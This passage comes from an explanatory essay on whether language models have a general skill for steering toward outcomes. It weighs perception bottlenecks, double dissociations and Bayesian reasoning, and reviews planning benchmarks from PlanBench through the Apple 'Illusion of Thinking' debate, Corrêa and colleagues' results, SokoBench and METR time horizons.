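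An uneven profile limits the shared-skill view in one way. Because inputs can't be better than perfect, the shared skill must be at least as high as the model's best score. A model that scores 0.88 at code has a steering skill of at least 0.88, so if it scores 0.27 on screens, its inputs there can't be better than about 0.31. The higher a model's best score, the worse its inputs must be wherever it fails. In practice this limit is loose, because the toy model ignores difficulty, and nobody knows how to compare the difficulty of a proof with that of a business.

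### An experiment with eyesight

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, carried out this kind of intervention on visual puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new case. The puzzles are easy for people but hard for models, which many researchers had attributed to weak reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models couldn't see the puzzles properly. They had a model describe each image in words, one at a time so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule, and then had a model solve the puzzle with the descriptions added.

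In a set of puzzles called ACRE, the solver has to work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a fairly weak model, got 22 percent right by itself and 34.5 percent when it used its own descriptions of the images. With descriptions written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, it got 82.5 percent. LLaVA-1.5 did the solving in all three cases, so its low score had mostly come from perceiving the images poorly. GPT-4o got 93 percent when it did the whole task alone.

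The result was less clear on another set, Mini-ARC, where GPT-4o solved 8 percent of the puzzles without descriptions and 20 percent with its own descriptions. The researchers read its reasoning on 50 puzzles and classified each failure by its earliest mistake. With descriptions, failures that began with misperception fell from 39 to 24, but failures that began with faulty reasoning rose from 5 to 13. Some of the reasoning mistakes had probably been there all along, hidden by the earlier mistakes in perception, so removing one cause of a low score may reveal another.

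The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about steering, because inferring a rule isn't the same as pursuing an outcome, and both models are now old. The researchers also told the describing model to pay attention to the objects, colours and shapes that people naturally notice. Deciding what matters in a picture is arguably part of solving the puzzle, so the descriptions may have supplied a little reasoning as well as perception. The ARC-AGI-3 games are closer to steering, because the player has to choose actions. There, software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning made its score nearly perfect, which is about as favourable a result as possible for the shared-skill view.

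### Prawns and peanuts

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have argued about a similar inference since the 1950s. Suppose a patient can recognise objects by touch but not by sight. This might only mean that sight is more fragile. But if another patient, with a different injury, can recognise objects by sight but not by touch, fragility can't explain both cases. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and many have taken it as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind. As the philosopher Martin Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* (2010), this is an inference to the best explanation. It can be a good inference, but it is never a proof, and it gets weaker when someone finds an equally good explanation.

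In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), the psychologist Nick Chater describes how two tasks might use almost exactly the same machinery, except that each needs one tiny component the other doesn't. Damage to either component would then ruin one task and leave the other intact. Chater's example is digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who had never seen the inside of a body might conclude that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

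Chater adds that the pattern can arise even when two tasks use all the same parts, as long as one of them has a backup. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left, but can't write neatly on a blackboard. A person with injured legs can write on the board from a chair, but can't pick fruit that way. Something similar may well affect language models. A model can run a faulty program, read the error message and try again within seconds, but it may not find out for weeks that it chose a bad product to sell. If so, the same mediocre steering would look excellent in programming, where the model can retry quickly and often, and poor in business.

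Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) built a neural network with a single mechanism and still found apparent double dissociations in its results, at the extremes of ordinary random variation. Anyone who searches hundreds of tasks for a model's worst failures will also find some extreme cases, and Google DeepMind's researchers chose their simple questions partly because earlier models had got them wrong. But chance can't explain every failure, since three leading models each gave the wrong answer about the library shelf on all three attempts.

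### What the profile rules out

A double dissociation does refute one kind of theory, which includes the uniform-skill view as applied to today's models. That view holds that the models have a general steering skill and that this skill alone determines how well they do. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof, by Schmidt and Biafora, that applies to any theory of this form. Suppose that scores on two tasks, C and D, depend only on a quantity p, and that neither score falls when p rises. If one system scores lower than another on C but higher on D, the C scores imply that it has less p and the D scores imply that it has more. Both can't be true, so the scores must depend on something besides p.

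Claude models are better than a typical adult at proving theorems but worse at judging whether two books will fit on a shelf. No single level of skill can explain this, however much harder one task is than the other.

People have uneven abilities too. A person who can run a company can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head, one of several human limits that Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention. Someone who holds the uniform-skill view could say that a general skill would produce even performance, so today's models don't have one. By the same reasoning, people wouldn't have one either, though if any creature steers in a general way, people do.

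The shared-skill view fares much better, and a rough calculation shows how much. Treat the three views as rival accounts of today's models and start by giving each the same probability, one third. Then ask how likely a jagged profile would be if each were true. The following numbers are only illustrative:

- On the uniform-skill view, 0.05. Models should do about equally well everywhere, so only misleading tests would make them look jagged.
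- On the shared-skill view, 0.6. The profile will be jagged if the inputs are uneven, which is likely but not certain.
- On the separate-skills view, 0.8. Habits that a model learns one domain at a time will nearly always end up at different levels.

We apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the matching number and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Because the starting probabilities are equal, this amounts to dividing each number by the sum of all three, 1.45. The uniform-skill view falls from 33 percent to about 3 percent, while the shared-skill view rises to 41 percent and the separate-skills view to 55 percent. The jagged profile nearly eliminates the uniform-skill view, but it favours separate skills over a shared skill by odds of only 4 to 3.

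The result depends heavily on the middle number. If it were 0.2, as a critic who finds missing inputs a far-fetched excuse might argue, the shared-skill view would get only 19 percent and the separate-skills view 76 percent. But 0.2 seems too low, because it would be surprising if a model had equally good inputs everywhere. Developers train models much more on text than on screens or shops, and reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

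Repeating the calculation for every new failure would also be a mistake, because failures can share a cause. Most of the wrong answers in the DeepMind test were visual errors, which a single weakness in vision might explain. If so, a hundred of them would be not much more informative than ten. High correlations between benchmark scores are not conclusive evidence of a shared skill either. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that one statistical factor explains 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but warns that shared training data or steady progress on everything could produce the same pattern.

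A single careful experiment could outweigh the whole uneven profile as evidence. Suppose a researcher supplies a missing input and the model's success rate jumps, and that such a jump is four times as likely on the shared-skill view as on the separate-skills view. The odds then go from 4 to 3 against the shared-skill view to 3 to 1 in its favour.

### Competence and performance

The toy model closely resembles a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in linguistics in the 1960s between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says when tired or distracted. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the distinction so that it doesn't require a machine to know anything. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational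 capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Cheating can let a student perform well without competence, and panic can make a competent student perform badly.

Researchers who study language models readily point out the first possibility, but Millière and Rathkopf think they often forget the second. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes the rule that a failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of explanation that might be compatible with a language model having the capacity despite failing.

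The test may require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. If a researcher shows a model two sentences and asks which is more grammatical, the model has to understand the question and report a judgement. If the researcher instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, the model often does better, although its grasp of grammar is the same.

A model may also fail when it has to answer immediately because the problem requires more steps in sequence than it can carry out before producing its next word. It succeeds on the same problem when it can write out its reasoning.

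Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier kept interfering with it until further training removed them. Interference might also explain the kiwi problem. A model trained on thousands of school problems, nearly all of which require every number given, could have a strong tendency to use the five small kiwis somewhere in its calculation. This is a guess that researchers could test.

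It can be hard to tell which of a test's demands are irrelevant to the skill being tested. Researchers found that models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but others showed that the models did much worse with a scrambled alphabet. These critics concluded that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. The original researchers answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a programming tool. Whether this answer works depends on whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy or just something this test requires.

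Millière and Rathkopf would count a task demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. By that standard, reading a blurry screen is auxiliary to steering outcomes, but noticing that a plan has failed isn't, because reaching an outcome in changing circumstances depends on it. Memory is in between, because storing a list of past moves seems like an input to the skill, while deciding which moves are worth remembering seems like part of it.

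### Uneven compared with whom?

People call a model uneven when its abilities don't match the human pattern, which is why Morris and colleagues describe jaggedness as "inherently anthropocentric". Their jaggedness index treats the average human profile as flat, even though people are good at recognising faces and poor at long division, and might look very uneven on tests designed around another species' abilities.

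*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, an online post, applies this objection to work. For most of history only people could do most jobs, so employers divided work into tasks that suited people and provided tools to match. A language model may therefore fail at one of these jobs because the job was designed for people. The post suggests that once AI agents outnumber people, jobs may change to suit the agents, and human abilities could then look like the uneven ones.

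A commenter replied that some goals don't depend on anyone's point of view, such as building a one-gigawatt power station, which people can do without language models but language models can't do without people. The author accepted that there is some difference in generality, but said that people have had thousands of years to develop tools and institutions for working together, while language models have had about two. In the author's view, a fair comparison would give the models tools that suit them as well as people's tools suit people.

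Unequal testing conditions have misled researchers before. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a departure from the human pattern as a defect. It is less useful for judging steering, where the standard is whether the system reaches its goal. The 15 businesses that Andon Labs gave to three models lost money, and that loss doesn't depend on any comparison with people. The objection can still help locate the missing inputs. A model that runs a business has to use websites and banks set up for people and deal with customers who expect a person, and models have trouble operating web pages.

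### Excuses that explain too much

It is easy to blame any failure on a bottleneck. Someone who takes every success as evidence of the shared skill, and says after every failure that the model had the skill but lacked an input, will never have to give up the shared-skill view and will learn nothing from the results.

The shared-skill view becomes testable when its supporters name the missing input in advance and measure it separately. If a model fails at operating screens because it sees badly, it should also fail when asked only to read text from a screen. It should do well on tasks that need equally long plans but no vision. And when a researcher supplies the missing input, the model's success rate should rise to roughly the level it reaches on other tasks of similar difficulty. If it doesn't, supporters can look for another bottleneck, which the Mini-ARC results show is sometimes reasonable.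 But each new explanation has to pass the same test, and a long series of failures would make the separate-skills view much more likely.

The help must also not include the skill itself. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate with limited information. Models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, but with those steps the models played reasonably well. The textbook uses this example to show that a whole system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. But if the added steps determined when the model thought ahead and when it checked a move, they supplied part of the steering. The improvement would then be evidence that models steer better with help, not that they already had the full skill and lacked only the inputs to use it.

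*Humans Are Spiky* has the same problem in its defence of models. It lists reasons a group of models would probably fail to build a power station: they see poorly, make little use of new tools, don't create tools for repetitive jobs and keep trying things that have already failed. It may be right that better software could reduce all of these failures, but only poor vision is clearly an input. Repeating an action that didn't work is bad steering by almost any definition, and software that stops the repetition is doing some of the steering.

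The toy model has a related flaw, because it treats skill and inputs as independent. A good steerer gets the inputs it lacks, as a short-sighted person does by asking someone to read a sign aloud. Gillen similarly predicted that a capable research model in an unfamiliar field would at least try to find what it was missing. So when a model fails because it lacks an input, the failure counts against its steering if it could easily have obtained that input, for example by looking up a fact, but is very weak evidence if it had no way of getting it.

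The Andon Labs businesses are hard to judge by this standard. The trial was short and the models couldn't send unsolicited messages, and no amount of skill could have changed either condition. But a model skilled at steering outcomes might still have found out early whether anyone wanted the product. Nobody has published a rerun with a longer trial or looser rules, so it isn't clear how much of the loss these conditions caused.

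A puzzle that states its starting position, permitted moves and goal in plain text would be a cleaner test, because a model can attempt it without vision, special knowledge or dealing with customers. If the model also has enough room to write out its reasoning, supporters of the shared-skill view have few ways to explain away a failure.

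## Do frontier models fail at simple planning?

In 2023, language models failed at planning puzzles that most people find easy, and several research groups concluded that such models can't plan. By 2026, the best models were solving much harder puzzles of the same kind about as often as programs built only to solve them. Because these puzzles state everything in plain text, few bottlenecks other than planning ability could explain a model's failure.

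### Blocksworld and its disguises

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in planning research. A hand moves blocks around a table one at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. In one small problem, block A sits on B and block D sits on C, with B and C on the table. The goal is to have C on top of A. The shortest plan has four actions: lift D off C, put D on the table, pick up C and place it on A. Finding it takes a little looking ahead, because the first two actions move a block that isn't part of the goal.

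Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file lists the facts that can be true, such as "x is on y", and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To pick up block x from the table, for example, x must be on the table, nothing may be on x, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards, the hand holds x and none of those three facts is true. A second file lists the blocks, the starting position and the goal. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the starting position to one where the goal is true. A program can check the plan action by action, so no person has to judge it.

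A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan using only these two files and has learned nothing from text. It works the same way whether an action is named "pick-up" or "attack". Researchers can therefore test a language model by replacing the meaningful names with arbitrary ones, which they call obfuscation. The puzzle stays the same, but the model can no longer rely on what it has read about stacking blocks.

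*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) contains a disguised version of the four-block problem, known as Mystery Blocksworld, in which "craves" means "is on top of". Object A craves object B, object D craves object C, and the goal is for C to crave A. GPT-3's plan failed at its first action, picking up A from the table, because A was on top of B.

### PlanBench

Many of the early results come from PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022 whose core is 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A later paper, also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 solved about 35 percent of them. People did much better. GPT-3 reached only 20 percent, even after extra training on 1,000 solved problems. In the Mystery version, GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems when the prompt included a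 worked example and only one when it didn't.

Valmeekam and colleagues explained these results by separating knowledge of the available actions from the ability to put them in an order that works. A request to plan a wedding mostly tests a model's knowledge of weddings, and the person asking will probably tolerate a few scheduling conflicts. Blocksworld supplies the actions and tests only the ordering. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 had plenty of knowledge but very little of the skill that the shared-skill view describes.

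A follow-up a year later gave stronger evidence. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) told GPT-4 what each disguised word meant in ordinary Blocksworld. If GPT-4 had lacked only the vocabulary, its score should have risen to about 35 percent, but it reached 10 percent. This result counts against a shared skill, because GPT-4 could translate well and could solve some block puzzles but mostly couldn't combine the two.

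The same paper reports the first big improvement. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of the Mystery problems, and 37.3 percent when the names were random strings of characters. But it solved only 23.6 percent of a set of larger problems that take 20 to 40 actions. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, and it wrote a complete plan for 54 of them. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem. OpenAI seemed to have limited how long this early version could reason, which may have lowered its scores.

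Progress over the following months was uneven. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems of five kinds. The full version of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode tied for the highest score among the models, 63.4 percent, while Fast Downward failed on only two problems. The models were good at stacking blocks and running elevators, but poor at directing a robot bartender or a robot that tidies a house. Goebel and Zips couldn't tell whether the good results came from reasoning or from memories of similar problems in the training data.

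### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which critics of AI took as proof that models don't really reason. The researchers gave four puzzles to reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made each puzzle gradually larger, and collected 25 attempts per model at each size.

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again, onto the largest. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves.

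Every model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude failed this puzzle with just three pairs, a version that takes 11 crossings. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles got too hard for them, although most were far below their output limits.

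Shojaee and colleagues' finding that attracted the most attention was that putting the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt didn't help. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps even when given them.

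This conclusion is fairly convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the supplied method determines every move. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in that prompt was a search that tries each legal move and backs up when stuck. A model that followed it would still have had to do nearly all the searching.

### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* is a short comment that Claude Opus largely wrote under the direction of a human researcher. Lawsen (2025) points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple study still marked models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen also cites outputs that describe the pattern for the Tower of Hanoi and then stop, with a remark that the full list would be too long.

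Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, nearly always wrote a correct one, although there were too few trials for firm statistics, according to a footnote. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could have worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that they had probably seen many times.

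In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and replied that output limits couldn't explain the remaining failures. With ten disks, the solution takes 1,023 moves, but the first wrong move usually came within the first hundred or so, long before a model would reach its output limit.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the same point by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and had trouble with as few as four. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress, which looks more like bad planning than a slip.

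The results for River Crossing were very different. Once the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with just four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. Repeating this routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but needs hardly any thought, whereas five pairs in a boat for three have very few safe routes. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

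### How small errors add up

Asking for a few moves at a time makes each answer shorter, but the model still has to get every move right. Suppose a model has learned the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly with probability p. If its errors are independent and it can't undo them, its probability of making M moves without an error is p^M. The table shows this probability for three values of p.

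| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that uses the right method with 99.9 percent accuracy per move will usually solve the puzzle with eight disks and almost always fail with twelve. We would therefore expect its score to collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if its plan were perfect and it made slips at a small, constant rate.

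The Apple results fit this only in part. If Claude's first error at ten disks usually comes by about the hundredth move, its accuracy per move is roughly 99 percent. That rate would explain its failures at eight disks and above, but it would also make Claude fail more than a quarter of the time at five disks, where it was nearly perfect. Claude also sometimes made an error before move 50 with twelve disks, though it had got past move 100 with ten. Its error rate must have risen as the puzzles got larger, and the simple formula doesn't explain why.

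Shojaee and colleagues ruled out randomness in word choice as the cause of the collapse. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, it collapsed no later than before, and in two of the puzzles it collapsed sooner. However, a model can also make mistakes that it would repeat every time, such as losing track of which disk is on top, and turning off the randomness does not prevent those.

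### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a test that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers give the model a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the test measures only execution, meaning how well the model carries out the steps.

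Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, yet without written reasoning even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Its accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

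The researchers also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single answer with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The eighteenfold difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is surprising at first, because all three models were released within months of one another and can add two-digit numbers.

According to a formula from the same paper, if a model's accuracy per step is p, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50 percent chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. So two models with nearly the same skill can look very different on long tasks, and one model can look very uneven across tasks that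 differ mainly in length.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than most real work, where a model can often notice and fix a mistake, although the formula assumes it can't. The puzzle tests were equally strict, since one illegal move failed the whole attempt. Someone moving real disks would see that a move was impossible and try another, so these scores understate what a model could do if it could see the board. But noticing and fixing mistakes is part of steering, so a model that never checks its position has a weakness in planning, not just in carrying out plans.

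### The reversal

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used far harder problems than PlanBench in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and 16 actions, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions.

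Each model got the PDDL files, two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a checking program accepted or rejected its plan. The researchers compared the models with three leading classical planners, which had 30 minutes per task.

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison, solved 204. The table gives the number solved out of 45 for each kind of problem. The "random names" column shows Gemini's results on obfuscated versions of the tasks.

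| Problem | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | 34 | 31 | 28 | 29 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack) | 44 | 40 | 18 | 23 |
| Painting floor tiles (Floortile) | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Running an elevator (Miconic) | 36 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Directing planetary rovers (Rovers) | 16 | 15 | 34 | 31 |
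| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 15 | 14 | 21 | 22 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) | 45 | 44 | 15 | 30 |
| Delivering packages (Transport) | 30 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 204 | 234 |

This result contradicts the claim that language models can't plan, at least for problems written out in full. But the models are inefficient planners. They needed large clusters of specialised chips, while the classical planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. The test also accepted any valid plan, however long, and classical planners are still well ahead at finding the shortest one.

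The table also shows that LAMA's abilities are uneven, though if any system has one planning skill that serves many domains, LAMA does. It applies the same general search program to every kind of problem, and the files give it all the relevant facts, so poor perception and missing knowledge can't explain its failures. It solved all 45 elevator tasks but only 10 of the floor-painting tasks. It beat Gemini by 18 tasks on the rovers and lost to it by 30 on the spanners.

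Differences in difficulty may explain some of this unevenness, but they can't explain why LAMA and Gemini do well on different tasks. That probably happens because every planner uses shortcuts to decide which actions to try first, and a shortcut that works well on elevator problems may mislead the planner on spanner problems. A shared skill can therefore produce uneven results even when no input is missing.

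Gemini's own scores don't show which kind of system it is. Its written reasoning for Blocksworld often follows a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. The language models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, as in the sandwich and spanner puzzles. On the separate-skills view, Gemini may have learned a recipe for each familiar puzzle. But its reasoning also contains general problem-solving methods, and someone with a good general method will often use it to find a recipe.

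### How much do familiar words matter?

Obfuscation should distinguish these possibilities, because a recipe that depends on recognising blocks or elevators won't work when every name is a random string. The next table compares the results with ordinary and random names. The PlanBench problems are much easier than the others, so the fairest comparison is the last column, which gives the share of successes lost when the names were randomised.

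| Model | Problems | Ordinary names | Random names | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench | 98% | 37% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Corrêa and colleagues | 44% | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | Corrêa and colleagues | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Corrêa and colleagues | 65% | 56% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Corrêa and colleagues | 68% | 64% | 6% |

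GPT-4's apparent planning skill disappeared without the familiar words, as the separate-skills view would predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped very little. It solved 231 of the disguised tasks, almost as many as the best classical planner, whose performance doesn't depend on names.

But Gemini may have seen through the disguise. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the eight puzzles from their structure. For instance, it inferred that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It never identified the other four (sandwiches, elevators, rovers and spanners).

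Gemini solved seven fewer tasks on the four puzzles it didn't recognise (134, down from 141) and seven fewer on the four it did (97, down from 104). If recognition explained its success, the first drop should have been much larger. This is some of the best evidence so far that a language model can plan from the rules alone. But developers may have trained newer models on disguised puzzles, which would make them better at this test without making them better planners in general.

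The remaining loss could arise because meaningful names save Gemini effort, rather than because it plans by association. Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and on some tasks it reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Meaningful names save people effort too, so most readers would probably find it harder to make C crave A than to put C on top of A. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes a "content effect", in which models reason less well about abstract or unfamiliar material, and lists it among the biases that models share with people.

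Other tests of recent models give more mixed results. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave PlanBench problems to models without tools. Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 97 percent of each kind of problem, including Mystery Blocksworld, but GPT-5.4 solved 33 percent of Mystery Blocksworld and 7 percent of a disguised set of delivery problems.

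The older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent on the same four kinds of problem, against 28 percent for GPT-5.4, so the results don't show that one company's models can plan and another's can't. A newer, larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at planning, so the cause may be a setting, such as how long it could reason. The researchers also used another language model to grade the plans, and the scores it gave the same answers varied by six to ten percentage points between gradings.

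### One box in a corridor

One of the simplest planning tasks that a recent model has failed is a version of Sokoban with a single box. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and the box in between. The player just has to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller OpenAI model on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long. All three became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 moves.

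The corridor task requires no planning, because only one direction is any use. The model has to count the identical squares in a line of text and then write the same move exactly that many times. An answer with one move too few counted as completely wrong. Monti and colleagues take the results as evidence of a basic limit on planning ahead, but they also suggest that a small chance of miscounting at each square, which adds up as the corridor gets longer, may explain the pattern.

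A second experiment in the paper supports this explanation. The models had access to a classical planner, so they only had to describe the corridor in PDDL and the planner would find the moves. If planning had been the problem, this should have solved it, but scores improved only modestly, probably because a model that miscounts the squares gives the planner the wrong corridor to solve.

La Malfa and colleagues repeated the test with corridors of 90 to 100 squares. GPT-5 solved 34 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, solved 78 percent. Adding a classical planner cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to 20 percent. A perfect planner should not hurt a model whose weakness is planning, so the drop probably came from the extra translation step, which could hurt a model already prone to copying errors.

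GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its trouble with corridors doesn't show that the models of late 2026 have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that they don't. A fairer version of the corridor test would state the number of squares and accept "right, 98 times" as an answer. A model that failed this version would have a real problem with planning.

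## Can models keep steering over long tasks and in unfamiliar settings?

In the planning puzzles, a model gets all the rules at the start and can solve each puzzle in a single answer. Running a business or a research project takes far longer, and the model has to discover some of the rules along the way.

In 2021, Ngo imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It is very good at finding patterns in the results, but when its developers run it for a month, it forgets what it is doing. In Ngo's explanation, the agent's short-term reasoning is general and powerful, but long-term memory is a specific skill, which it never learned because nothing in training rewarded remembering over a month.

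Yudkowsky answered by citing a language model called Transformer-XL. As he recalled, it had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and still worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold increase surprising, but a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold increase after seeing a tenfold one.

The shared-skill view counts memory as an input, so Ngo's agent doesn't contradict it. But an agent that has forgotten its goal is no longer steering towards it. To tell a lack of memory from a lack of skill, researchers need to test how the agent performs when they provide the memory, and whether a model with the facts available changes a failing plan.

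### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a program can score, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

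P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks. At that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

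In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures alone would give a little over four months, but they come from different sets of tasks. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

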